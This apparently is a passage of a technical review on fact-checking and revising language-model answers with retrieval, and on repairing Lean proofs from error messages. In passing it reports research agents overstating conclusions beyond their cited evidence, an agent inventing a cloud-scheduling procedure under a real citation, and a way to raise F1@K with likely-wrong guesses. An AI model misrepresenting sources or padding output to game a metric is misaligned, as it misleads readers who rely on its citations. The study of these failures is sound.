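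For most factual questions, it seems best to search before drafting an answer, then search again for specific claims in the draft. In the CRITIC experiments, searching first produced nearly all of the gain on one set of questions, while revision improved the answers considerably on another.

The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025), which tested four methods that cite while writing and four that add citations to a finished draft. Human raters found that the cited sources supported every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterward and 69% of those with citations added during writing. The paper calls this measure "answer correctness", but the raters did not check whether the claims were true. Access to documents mattered far more than when the citations were added. On FEVER, a set of claims to check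 against Wikipedia, adding retrieval to a method that cites while writing raised its citation score from 27% to 77%. Nearly all the methods ran on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, so the nine-point difference may not hold for much stronger models.

Adding text to a fact-checking model's prompt can make it less accurate. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, gave five open models a claim and the evidence needed to judge it, then padded the prompt with text about llamas. On one set of claims, Qwen2.5-7B was right 62% of the time with no evidence and 82% with the evidence alone. With the evidence in the middle of a 16,384-token prompt, its accuracy was 52%, barely above chance. Qwen3-32B never fell below 76% with the evidence in the middle, so stronger models probably tolerate long prompts better. Text about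 llamas is also easier to ignore than a page about the right subject but the wrong year. Most of the models did best when the evidence came at the start or end of the prompt, and a builder can easily put it there.

RARR's limit on edits protects good drafts from bad edits. On Natural Questions, RARR left alone 90% of the drafts that were already almost fully attributed. But the limit also blocks necessary rewrites. Some answers to open-ended forum questions rested on a false premise, and no 50-character edit could fix them. Automatic attribution on that set rose only from 18.5% to 18.9%. When an edit is rejected, a builder could have the model write a new draft from the evidence.

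The editing step also needs the strongest model. When Gao and colleagues used a smaller PaLM to write the questions, automatic attribution after revision on Natural Questions hardly changed (54.6% against 54.9%). When the smaller model did the editing too, attribution fell to 49.9%.

### FIDES and the case for searching with statements

*Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system that keeps RARR's comparison and editing steps but changes the search. FIDES splits the draft into short factual statements, replaces pronouns with the names they stand for, and uses each statement as a query. Like RARR, it fetches five pages per query and keeps one four-sentence passage. It then groups the passages by the draft sentence they relate to, so that two pages can together support a sentence with two facts.

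Yan and colleagues argue that RARR's questions often don't address a claim's main point. For example, when a draft called Mount Rainier one of the world's most dangerous volcanoes, RARR generated a question about its height. They also point out that RARR's automatic score never falls when the report includes more passages, because each sentence keeps its best match. They added a precision score, roughly the share of the evidence text that supports at least one sentence, and combined the two scores. Across six sets of questions, FIDES scored 0.13 to 0.19 higher than RARR on this combined measure, depending on the underlying model.

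Most of that advantage existed before any rewriting. On Natural Questions with GPT-3.5, editing raised FIDES's attribution score from 0.665 to 0.681 and RARR's from 0.508 to 0.556. FIDES found better support for the unedited drafts, but its editing raised the score less than RARR's did. On another dataset, FIDES's score fell slightly after editing, from 0.801 to 0.799. Yan and colleagues report "abnormal editing" rates of 20% for Llama 3 70B and 43.75% for GPT-3.5. Their examples mark whole experimental settings as abnormal, so these rates probably don't count individual edits.

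Gao and colleagues used the peach example to warn against queries that state the claim. FIDES's scores can't show whether their concern was justified, because a page that repeats a false claim raises attribution as much as a page that confirms a true one. The comparison also leaves out preservation. A cautious builder could run both kinds of query for each claim and look more closely wherever the results disagree.

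### Models that search while they write

Current research assistants usually search, read and search again before writing a long report with citations, rather than waiting for a finished draft to check. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven such systems for smoothed claims, which sentence-by-sentence checks can miss. A smoothed claim is a conclusion that has some support in the cited documents but is stronger or broader than they justify.

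In one report, for example, a system concluded that models built on self-attention need substantially fewer parameters and are less prone to overfitting. Some vision models of this type do perform well with less computing power in some comparisons, but the evidence also showed that they often have at least as many parameters as the alternatives and can overfit more when data are scarce.

To find such claims, Singha Roy and colleagues had a model extract each report's main conclusions. One agent then searched the full text of the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A judging model compared the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The table shows the results for about 65 reports per system on ResearcherBench, a set of research questions.

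| System | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Sol 5.6 with search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT Luna 5.6 with search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

These percentages are rough. Two people who scored 73 of the claims gave the same score to 58% of them, and one of the two confirmed only 62% of the claims the judge had scored 3 or higher. This imprecision can't explain the large gap between Gemini and the GPT systems, but it might explain smaller differences.

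One likely cause is that the systems read very little of what they cite. Luna opened 95 of its 496 cited pages (19%), and Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). For the rest, Luna relied on search-result excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. RARR's four-sentence passages were probably not much longer, but RARR chose them from the text of the fetched pages to answer a specific question about the draft.

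Singha Roy and colleagues then turned search off, gave both models the full text of the documents they had cited and had them write the reports again. They also tried telling the models to match each claim's strength to the evidence. Luna's average score fell from 1.95 to 1.88 with the instructions alone, 1.80 with the documents alone and 1.52 with both. Sonnet 5's average started at 2.54, and the corresponding scores were 2.23, 2.38 and 1.78. With both changes, the share of claims scoring 3 or above fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. The advice to read little therefore suits a strong model writing a synthesis much less well than it suited small models judging single claims.

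In the same study, models revised their reports with search off, and the reports were graded on expert-written criteria independent of the smoothing score. Revising without any documents raised the grades by 0.4 points for Luna and 1.1 for Sonnet 5, neither statistically significant. With all the cited documents, the gains were 4.1 and 9.7 points. With only the extracted evidence for and against each conclusion, they were 4.4 and 12.0, although the prompts were between a fifth and a tenth as long. Some of the gains may come from length, since the revised reports were at least twice as long as the originals and longer reports can meet more criteria. Still, the results favour giving the reviser a short list of supporting and opposing passages, whereas RARR uses one passage per question.

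### Citations that do not support the text

Checking that a link works won't catch a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the claim. *OpenBioRQ*, a 2026 test of research agents on unsolved biomedical questions, audited 4,649 citations to real papers. A judging model rated 37.4% as supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. A second judge put the last figure at 10.6%. Both judges read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support in the body of a paper.

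*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation with higher citation accuracy than *OpenBioRQ* found, ranging from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. Some of the difference comes from how support is defined, because full and partial support together come to 84% in *OpenBioRQ*. Its questions were also unusually hard.

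*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces individual errors through a system in which several agents pass notes to one another. In one case, the agent that wrote the research notes invented a procedure, including commands, for scheduling computing capacity on a Google cloud service, and cited the real documentation page as its source. Such inventions can survive later stages when another agent rewords them more vaguely and keeps the citation.

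When a cited source does not support a claim, the loop should look for support elsewhere before changing the text. The notes cited only an OECD survey for their figures on pension funds' infrastructure investments. The survey did not support the figures, but other documents the agent had did. Deleting the figures would have removed supported information.

### What a supporting page leaves open

Huang's review distinguishes faithfulness to a source from factual correctness, using the example of a question about who holds an office now and a page that names the previous holder. Copying that name would be faithful to the page but wrong. A checker that compares the draft only with this page would reject the new holder's name, the correct answer, because the page doesn't support it.

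Dates help with stale pages but don't solve the problem. In the peach example, the newer article reported that South Carolina had replaced California as the top producer, and Gao and colleagues used it to show that a source can be out of date. But California has long grown far more peaches than South Carolina, so the newer article was probably the wrong one to trust. RARR also once changed a correct statement that a television series had aired on NBC, because it found an accurate page about a different broadcast of the series, on the rerun channel MeTV.

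Counting pages that agree is unreliable too, since several may come from one article. Tracking where each passage came from is sensible, but it had mixed results in an experiment that Huang describes. The system, ASTUTE RAG, labels each passage by its origin and groups the accounts that agree. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on Natural Questions and lowered it by 0.7 on TriviaQA. They identify each passage's source, but the model must still determine which sources are trustworthy.

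RARR's scoring counts a claim as supported if one source backs it, however many others disagree. For some uses, Gao and colleagues suggest a stricter rule that also requires that no source contradict the claim. *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that treats disagreement as a warning sign. The system compares each claim in a news summary with the original article, Wikipedia and the open web, and has two models from different developers judge it. It edits only when the evidence of contradiction passes a threshold. Xie and Ni report better factual consistency, but the three sources are not fully independent, because a Wikipedia entry and a web page can both rely on the same news report.

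Some web pages are written to mislead. In August 2026 the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, put 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that every chatbot caught this falsehood. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports that the chatbots debunked most of the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

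That result is encouraging, but 30 questions is a small test. Widely reported falsehoods also often have published rebuttals that a search can find, while new or obscure ones may have none. Singha Roy and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhu and others in which a single misleading document could lead research agents to false conclusions. RARR's design allows users to restrict the search to sources they trust, which lowers this risk but means the search finds less.

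Finding no support is weak evidence against a claim unless a true claim of that kind would probably have left a trace. Suppose a search finds support for a share *t* of true claims and a share *u* of false ones. After a search that finds nothing, the odds that the claim is true become

odds before × (1 − *t*) / (1 − *u*).

If a claim is 80% likely to be true before a search, the effect of finding no support depends on *t* and *u*, the chances that the search would find support if the claim were true or false. For a famous person, *t* might be 0.95 and *u* 0.05, and finding no support lowers the probability to about 17%. For somebody who appears in one local news story, *t* might be 0.2, and with the same *u* the probability only falls to 77%. Gao and colleagues met this problem with news summaries about little-known people, where a search could return a different person of the same name.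 The automatically measured attribution score for those summaries fell from 18.3% to 16.9% after revision.

Some true statements lack sources because they are too obvious to write down, such as that video games require electricity. RARR tends to keep claims it finds no support for, which preserves these statements but also leaves made-up ones in the text. A loop that deletes every unsupported claim removes the true ones too. With a third verdict, "not found", the loop can flag such claims for a reader or search again with different words before changing the text.

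## Fact-checking a long answer claim by claim

RARR starts from questions about a draft, so it misses any claim those questions don't cover. A claim-by-claim fact-checker starts by listing everything the draft states. Suppose a model writes this about Amelia Earhart: "She was an inspiring American aviator, born on July 24, 1898."

1. **Split the text.** A model breaks it into atomic claims: she was American, she was an aviator, she was born on July 24, 1898.
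2. **Make each claim understandable alone.** "She was born on July 24, 1898" is useless as a search query, so the model replaces "she" with "Amelia Earhart".
3. **Drop what nobody can check.** No source can settle whether somebody was inspiring.
4. **Gather evidence.** The program searches the web or a fixed collection of documents.
5. **Give a verdict.** A model compares each claim with the passages and labels it supported, refuted or, in some systems, unverifiable.
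6. **Rewrite only the refuted claims.** The model changes 1898 to 1897 and leaves the rest alone.

The three systems that set this pattern, FActScore, FacTool and SAFE, were built mainly to find and count errors, and they do not rewrite the answer.

### From FActScore to SAFE

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) checked biographies written by language models against Wikipedia. It scored individual claims rather than whole sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Freelancers checked biographies of 183 people by three systems, all now long out of date. They found support for 42.5% of the facts from InstructGPT, 58.3% of those from ChatGPT and 71.5% of those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web. The supported share of ChatGPT's facts fell from 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure, and all three systems made more mistakes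 toward the end of a biography.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, which estimated a model's overall score with an error of less than 2%. That is accurate enough for ranking models, but the overall score is an average, so false accepts and false rejects cancel out in it, which they don't do in a revision loop.

Using the score also means assuming that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally and that the source never contradicts itself. Even with biographies and Wikipedia, these assumptions are only roughly true. Min and colleagues examined 30 PerplexityAI claims that the freelancers had marked unsupported. Thirteen contradicted a sentence in Wikipedia, and seven were about things the page would probably have mentioned if they were true. Five were subjective, and the freelancers had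 marked three by mistake.

*FacTool* (Chern et al., 2023) extended the method to other kinds of text. For factual answers, a model extracts claims of at most 15 words, replaces pronouns with what they refer to, and writes two search queries for each claim. For a literature review, a claim is a paper's title, authors and year, and the evidence comes from Google Scholar. FacTool's only verdicts are true and false, so it has to pick one even when the search finds nothing useful.

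SAFE, which Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2024, searches more persistently, making up to five Google queries per claim. DailyAI reports that SAFE agreed with human raters on 72% of claims, and VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking* gives the total as roughly 16,000 claims. Whether "superhuman" is fair depends on who was right when they disagreed. Wei and colleagues examined 100 of the disagreements and sided with SAFE in 76. But the raters were crowd workers, and specialists would have been a harder test.

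### Factual precision and F1@K

If an answer contains *N* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, its factual precision is *S*/*N*. Precision ignores whatever the answer leaves out, so a model can score perfectly by making one safe statement. Wei and colleagues therefore added a measure of recall. It uses a number *K*, roughly how many supported claims a reader would want:

recall at *K* = min(*S*/*K*, 1).

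F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

or 0 if no claim is supported.

With *K* set to 64, an answer with 34 supported and 6 unsupported claims has a precision of 34/40 = 0.85, a recall of 34/64 = 0.53, and an F1@64 of 0.65. As long as *S* is below *K*, the F1 formula simplifies to 2*S*/(*N* + *K*), which is 68/104 here. The table shows how different revisions would change the scores.

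| Version of the answer | Supported | Unsupported | Precision | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34 | 6 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Six unsupported claims deleted | 34 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Six unsupported claims corrected | 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Only the ten safest claims kept | 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.27 |

The last three versions have the same precision, although a reader could tell them apart. F1@K can distinguish them, but it depends heavily on *K*. The original answer would score 0.92 at *K* = 34 and 0.31 at *K* = 178. In results that *HalluLens* (2025) reproduces, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at *K* = 64 and 66.4 at *K* = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of the models tested (92.8) but an F1@64 of only 73.5.

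A less obvious flaw of F1@K is that a model could raise its expected score by adding guesses that are more likely wrong than right. When an answer has fewer than *K* supported claims, adding another claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported exceeds *S*/(*N* + *K*), which is half the current F1@K. For the original answer, that threshold is 33%. It is therefore safest to report precision alongside F1@K.

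### EAVer and FactCorrector

Checking every claim separately is slow, and related claims often lead to the same pages. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) replaced the fixed sequence of steps with a single trained agent. The agent groups claims about the same person or thing and rates its confidence in each claim. If it is highly confident about a whole group, it gives the verdicts without searching. Otherwise it searches, writes a short note on what it found and reuses the note for related claims.

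To train the agent, Zheng and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the correct verdicts and had it produce example runs with real searches. They then trained smaller models on 1,447 of these runs. The smaller models do not have access to the correct verdicts when checking new answers.

The table shows each system's false accept rate, which is the percentage of unsupported claims it labelled as supported. The older pipelines ran on GPT-4.1. VeriFastScore is an earlier trained fact-checker and also the source of one test set. People labelled the claims in the other test set, FaStFact-Bench.

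| Fact-checker | Searches per answer | False accepts, VeriFastScore | False accepts, FaStFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0 | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 68.8% | 42.1% |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 56.6% | 47.4% |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 38.3% | 36.3% |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 41.6% | 35.9% |

EAVer does far better than the same model without training and needs very few searches, but it still passes more than a third of unsupported claims. The true share may be higher, because the test scores verdicts only on claims that EAVer extracted, and any false claim it overlooks stays in the answer.

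Skipping the search also leads to errors. On VeriFastScore, 85.1% of EAVer's high-confidence verdicts were right, so about one in seven was wrong. Accuracy was lowest for medium-confidence claims, at 67.3%, compared with 80.4% for low-confidence ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that familiar claims lead to vague searches. For instance, a query about Einstein winning the Nobel Prize in 1922 finds pages that mention both the 1921 prize and its presentation in 1922.

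*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) added the rewriting step. The system gives every claim a starting probability of 0.5, then raises or lowers it based on passages that support or contradict the claim. A claim counts as true above 0.5, false below it, and unverified at exactly 0.5. The rewriting model receives the false claims with the related passages. It also receives the unverified claims, which it is supposed to leave out of the new version. The loop keeps a new version only if its measured precision is higher.

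On VELI5, a set of answers to questions from Reddit, FactCorrector raised precision from 0.78 to 0.97 with Llama 3.3 and from 0.62 to 0.84 with gpt-oss-120b. These gains need some discounting because the same fact-checker guided the rewriting and graded the result. Llama also reached 0.95 when it corrected the answers from memory, without evidence, possibly because the models had seen the Reddit threads in training. Correcting from memory worked much less well on biographies, where it lowered precision with two of the four models. FactCorrector gained almost nothing on history answers that started above 89% precision on average.

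A small human check of 30 answers was more worrying. Reviewers found that FactCorrector had fixed 67.4% of the wrong claims but fully preserved only 60.9% of the correct ones. The answers averaged 2.3 wrong and 4.4 correct claims, so the system repaired about 1.6 errors per answer and lost at least 1.2 correct claims. Precision barely changes when correct claims are deleted, because they drop out of both the numerator and the denominator.

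Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also ran the system on 100 true statements for which the evidence included contradictory passages. The system preserved the meaning of 87% of the statements with Mixtral, but only 60% with Llama.

### Training on factuality verdicts

A developer can also use the verdicts as a reward to train the model to make fewer errors in its first draft. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) identifies two obstacles. A model can earn a higher reward by giving less detail, and a full check with dozens of searches is too slow to run on every attempt during reinforcement learning.

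*Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its own method with two reward designs. The first gives a graded score from VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker, and adds credit for detail and relevance to discourage very short answers. The second gives a single pass or fail based on retrieved evidence. Both penalise the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores answers without live searches, using a checklist of verified facts and a model that estimates truthfulness, both prepared before training. The original model could already state the facts on the checklist, so this method mostly teaches a model to use facts it has already learned and can't supply new ones.

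Training on verdicts has improved the individual parts of the checking loop. It greatly reduced EAVer's false accepts. A second round of training, which corrected only EAVer's wrong verdicts, cut false accepts in the Qwen2.5-7B version from 38.5% to 34.2% without lowering its overall score.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used FactCorrector's output to train a 5-billion-parameter model that rewrites an answer in one step, with no searches. With Llama as the grader, the small model's relative gain in precision was nearly the same as the full system's (0.25 against 0.27). With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the small model gained 0.08 and the full system 0.36. A one-step corrector like this probably needs testing with a grader that didn't help create its training data.

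### An audit of 606 refuted claims

Most evaluations of these loops assume the fact-checker's verdicts are correct. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) checked those verdicts by hand in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*.

One experiment used 160 questions about heart disease. 100 described a patient, based on published case reports, and 60 asked for facts. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory in six or seven sentences and was told not to hedge. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, split each answer into claims, compared each claim with five passages from four European Society of Cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025, and labelled it supported, refuted or unverifiable. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the refuted claims for up to three rounds, with a new check after each.

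The study compared four ways of retrieving the passages. The coarse set-up kept most tables whole, while the fine one stored each recommendation separately. The other two also used the fine passages, but one searched only the right guideline and the other only the right section of it. These filters relied on information about which section each question came from, which might not be available in a real system. Three runs of each set-up produced 1,920 final answers in total.

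During the first check, the verifier refuted 606 claims, and Masimov and colleagues audited every one. Only 284 were real errors. The verifier was wrong about another 235, which agreed with the guidelines. Another 50 were correct according to another source and did not contradict the guidelines, and 37 followed a different version of a guideline. Baghirli, a practising internist, confirmed the real errors.

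| Retrieval set-up | Claims refuted | Real errors | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse passages | 141 | 63 | 44.7% |
| Fine passages | 154 | 72 | 46.8% |
| Fine, right guideline only | 157 | 71 | 45.2% |
| Fine, right section only | 154 | 78 | 50.6% |

Anyone who trusted the verifier would therefore have counted about twice as many errors as it really found. But it accepted 14,274 claims, so its 235 mistaken rejections amount to less than 2% of the correct claims it read. Real errors were also rare, so even this low false-reject rate produced about as many false alarms as real finds.

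The 284 cases contained 59 distinct errors, because the same error often appeared in several runs or set-ups. Most were close to correct. Twenty-five gave a wrong number, such as a shifted threshold, and 14 changed the strength or direction of a recommendation. Only six cited a guideline for something it did not contain.

#### How correction both helped and harmed

The verifier still refuted 76 claims in the final answers. Of these, 27 were false alarms and 49 were genuine errors. The loop had failed to fix 26 of the genuine errors, and rewriting had introduced 17, which the study reports as 35%. The other six were version mismatches or new errors.

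The loop reduced the number of errors from 284 to 49, but it introduced 17 of those 49, about a third, itself.

Masimov and colleagues report an overall reduction of roughly tenfold, but they compare 284 claims with 32 final answers that contained a genuine error. Counting claims in both cases gives a drop from 284 to 49, or nearly sixfold. Both comparisons leave out any error that the verifier accepted.

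Much of the damage came from rewriting correct claims that the verifier had wrongly refuted. Of 75 distinct claims of this kind, 15 became errors and 17 became weaker or vaguer. The rewriting model had been instructed to fix a problem that did not exist. Rewriting worked better on real errors. It corrected 38 of the 59, reduced another eight to weaker but defensible statements, and replaced four with new errors.

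To estimate what the verifier had missed, Baghirli reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing any verdicts and found five errors. The sample deliberately included more of the doubtful claims, and adjusting for this gives an estimated error rate of 3.2% (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). That would be about 450 errors across all accepted claims, with a range of 95 to 963.

The verifier therefore probably missed more errors than the 284 it caught. If the missed errors stayed in the text, the total fell by about a third, from about 740 to 500, though the reduction could be anywhere from about 20% to 60%. The loop was still worth running, but the final answers contained more errors than the 1.7% of answers counted as wrong would suggest.

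#### What the recall figures measure

In the study, a single run caught 35.6% to 41.2% of the errors, depending on the set-up, and three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Both ranges are shares of the 59 distinct errors that the verifier flagged at least once, in any run or set-up. The 59 exclude errors it never flagged, so these figures don't measure how many errors the system missed entirely. For the same reason, it means little that the four set-ups together caught all 59.

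The low single-run figures may also understate the verifier's consistency. Each run started with a newly written answer, so some errors that a run "missed" may not have been in that run's answer. The study doesn't separate variation in the answers from variation in the checking, which a builder could do by checking one fixed answer three times.

Agreement between set-ups helped somewhat in identifying real errors. Of the distinct claims flagged by all four set-ups, 56.4% were real errors, compared with 26.0% of those flagged by only one. Repeating a check is cheap, since processing an answer cost less than two cents per set-up.

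#### What a second verifier added

Masimov and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 judge all 606 refuted claims and 300 accepted ones, using the same passages. It agreed with the first verifier on 74.2% of the claims. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and equals 1 when two judges always agree, was 0.505.

GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors, but it also repeated 113 of the first verifier's 235 mistakes. If the loop had rewritten only the claims that both models refuted, the share of rewritten claims that were real errors would have risen from 47% to 61%, but 50 real errors would have gone uncorrected. This gain is modest for a much stronger model. Both verifiers saw the same five passages, and GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so their mistakes were probably not independent.

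The second verifier was more useful on accepted claims. It disputed only 11 of the 300. Baghirli found that three of those 11 were wrong, compared with two of 89 randomly chosen claims that it had not disputed. These numbers are small, but it seems sensible to have an expert check the claims on which verifiers disagree.

### Why fact-checkers misjudge claims

One reason is poor evidence. In *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chen, He and Li (2026) cite accuracies of 54.2% to 72.8% for systems that find their own evidence and over 81.6% for systems given evidence chosen by people. To improve the search, they turned the public guidelines of Agence France-Presse's fact-checkers into instructions that a model can consult while it works. Accuracy on real-world claims rose by 2.2 to 4.8 points, mostly because evidence gathering improved.

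Better evidence helps only if the model uses it. In *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked models for a verdict and the sentences behind it, then deleted those sentences and asked again. A model that relies on the evidence should usually switch to "not enough information". On claims about Wikipedia articles, GPT-4o-mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the deletion, and Llama-3.1-8B kept 56%. Some of this remaining accuracy is legitimate, because another sentence may support the same claim. But Llama kept about a third of its original accuracy even after four rounds of deletions, which suggests that it was partly answering from memory.

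In a revision loop, if the model that wrote an error also checks it from memory, it is doing intrinsic self-correction, regardless of what the search results contain.

Ordinary training made Llama rely even less on the evidence. After learning from claims paired with evidence, its accuracy rose to 96.2%, but it kept 89% of that accuracy when the cited sentences were removed. Deng and colleagues then added training examples without the evidence, labeled "not enough information". Accuracy stayed at 95.7%, and the model kept only about 1% of it when the cited sentences were removed. On climate claims, however, the new training lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 74.9%, so relying strictly on evidence can lead to fewer correct verdicts when the evidence is incomplete.

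A draft can also influence how a model reads the evidence. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in descriptions of images, sound and video. Their system lists what is in the source before any draft exists, then compares that list with the draft. A text-based loop could summarise the retrieved passages before the model sees the claim.

A correction loop can also make a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it, as in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026). For example, if the exact date of Amelia Earhart's birth is in doubt, the answer can still give the year. Across five models and two sets of questions, this balanced errors against retained information better than deleting claims did.

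The method uses the model's confidence to decide which claims to weaken, but a developer could use a fact-checker's verdict instead. That would still lose some correct detail. In the cardiology study, 11 of the 18 distinct claims that were correct according to another source were weaker after revision.

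## Repairing formal proofs with a proof assistant's error messages

A proof assistant only applies fixed logical rules, so it needs no outside evidence. A fact-checker can misjudge a claim because it relies on a model to find and interpret evidence. However, a proof written for a proof assistant must include the steps a mathematician would skip.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most recent systems use Lean. A proof starts with a formal statement, and Lean shows what is left to prove as a goal, along with the facts available for proving it. The user or model then writes tactics, which are commands that change the goal. For example, one tactic splits a goal into cases, and another rewrites an expression using a known equation. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

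Tactics are programs and can contain bugs, so Lean's kernel checks every step of the complete formal proof they build. Lean treats statements as types. Just as 7 has the type "natural number", a proof has the statement it proves as its type. The kernel accepts a proof only if its type is the theorem being proved.

Lean also has a placeholder, `sorry`, for leaving a gap in a proof to fill later. An automated loop has to reject any proof that still contains `sorry`.

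A proof assistant has *r* close to 1 and *f* close to 0 in the earlier formula for accuracy after revision, so the loop gets the benefits of the oracle setting without an answer key. The remaining questions are how often a model can repair a rejected proof and whether repair takes less compute than writing a new one. Acceptance establishes only the formal statement, which may not match what its author meant.

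### A failed proof and its repair

Li, Tian and Wang (2026), in *Compile to Compress*, reproduce a real failure. The theorem is that 12 divides 4ⁿ⁺¹ + 20 for every natural number *n*. A model with 8 billion parameters set out to show that 4ⁿ⁺¹ always leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 12. This is true, and it would be enough, because 4 + 20 = 24. The central part of its proof, with comments added, was:

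```lean
have h5 : 4 ^ (n + 1) % 12 = 4 := by
  -- use induction on the exponent
  induction (n + 1) with
  | zero => simp                                     -- first case
  | succ m ih => rw [Nat.pow_succ, Nat.mul_mod, ih]  -- later cases
```

The symbol `%` gives the remainder, and the `simp` tactic simplifies the goal. Induction proves a statement for the first number, then shows that if it holds for one number, it holds for the next.

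Lean rejected the first case with the message "unsolved goals" and displayed this state:

```
h4 : n + 1 ≥ 1
⊢ False
```

The available fact comes first, and the goal follows the ⊢ sign. Nobody can prove False unless the available facts contradict each other, and here they don't. The proof fails because induction on the exponent starts at 0, where 4⁰ = 1 leaves a remainder of 1, and the simplifier reduced "1 = 4" to False. The fact `h4` doesn't help, because the induction replaces *n* + 1 with a new variable that can be 0.

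Lean returned two more errors. One, "no goals to be solved", marked a step with nothing left to prove. The other was an unsolved goal that follows easily from an earlier line of the proof, but that line used a different notation and `simp` did not connect the two.

The model responded that the proof shouldn't be trying to establish False, and dropped the original plan. The new proof uses induction on *n* and covers the whole expression at once, so the first case is 4¹ + 20 = 24. Lean accepted it. The error message had given the exact location and the impossible goal, but the model still had to find a better place to start the induction.

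### What each kind of message reveals

Three kinds of error message accounted for 52% of one 8-billion-parameter prover's errors on MiniF2F, a set of problems at the level of high-school competitions. The table shows how often Li and colleagues' larger, 32-billion-parameter model fixed each kind of error. It covers only the MiniF2F problems that the original version of that model had failed to solve in 64 attempts.

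| Lean's message | Meaning | Errors fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to synthesize | Lean couldn't automatically find a required property, such as that a set is finite | 4.04% |
| Unknown identifier | The proof uses a name that Lean can't find, such as an invented theorem | 1.38% |
| Type mismatch | An expression has the wrong type, such as a proof of a different statement | 0.81% |
| Unsolved goals | The tactics ended with something left to prove | 0.34% |
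| `linarith` failed | An automatic tactic for linear inequalities couldn't prove the goal | 0.07% |
| Maximum recursion depth reached | Lean hit a limit on nested computation | 0.00% |

The percentages are tiny partly because these problems are hard and one unsolved problem can produce dozens of failed proofs. The differences between rows are more useful, although some are based on few fixes.

An unknown name or a type mismatch points to a particular expression, which a model can often correct by looking up the right theorem. An unsolved goal shows the exact state of the proof but not whether the goal is true. The failure of an automatic tactic is even less informative, because the claim may be false, may need another fact, or may be true but beyond what the tactic can prove.

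A timeout means only that a step took too long, so the step may still be correct. It makes more sense to split the step or choose a faster tactic than to change the mathematics.

### Repairing a whole failed proof

*Baldur* (First et al., 2023) tested repair on 6,336 theorems in the proof assistant Isabelle. One model wrote a complete proof. If Isabelle rejected it, a second model received the theorem, the failed proof and the error message, and wrote another proof. The second model's training data paired the first model's failures with human proofs of the same theorems as targets.

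Using all 16 attempts per theorem to write new proofs solved 34.8% of theorems, while using half of them for repairs solved 36.3%. A repair model that never saw the error messages did no better than writing new proofs with the same number of attempts, so the messages seem to account for the whole gain. Showing the proof-writing model the lines that came before the theorem in its source file helped much more, raising its score to 40.9%.

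In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) added repair to models that reason at length before writing a Lean proof. After a failure, the model is given its earlier reasoning, the proof and Lean's messages, and it can revise the proof up to twice. A problem counts as solved if any of 32 attempts succeeds. On this measure, repair raised the 32-billion-parameter model's MiniF2F score from 88.1% to 90.4%. It also raised the number of problems solved on PutnamBench, a set of 644 problems from the Putnam competition, from 43 to 57.

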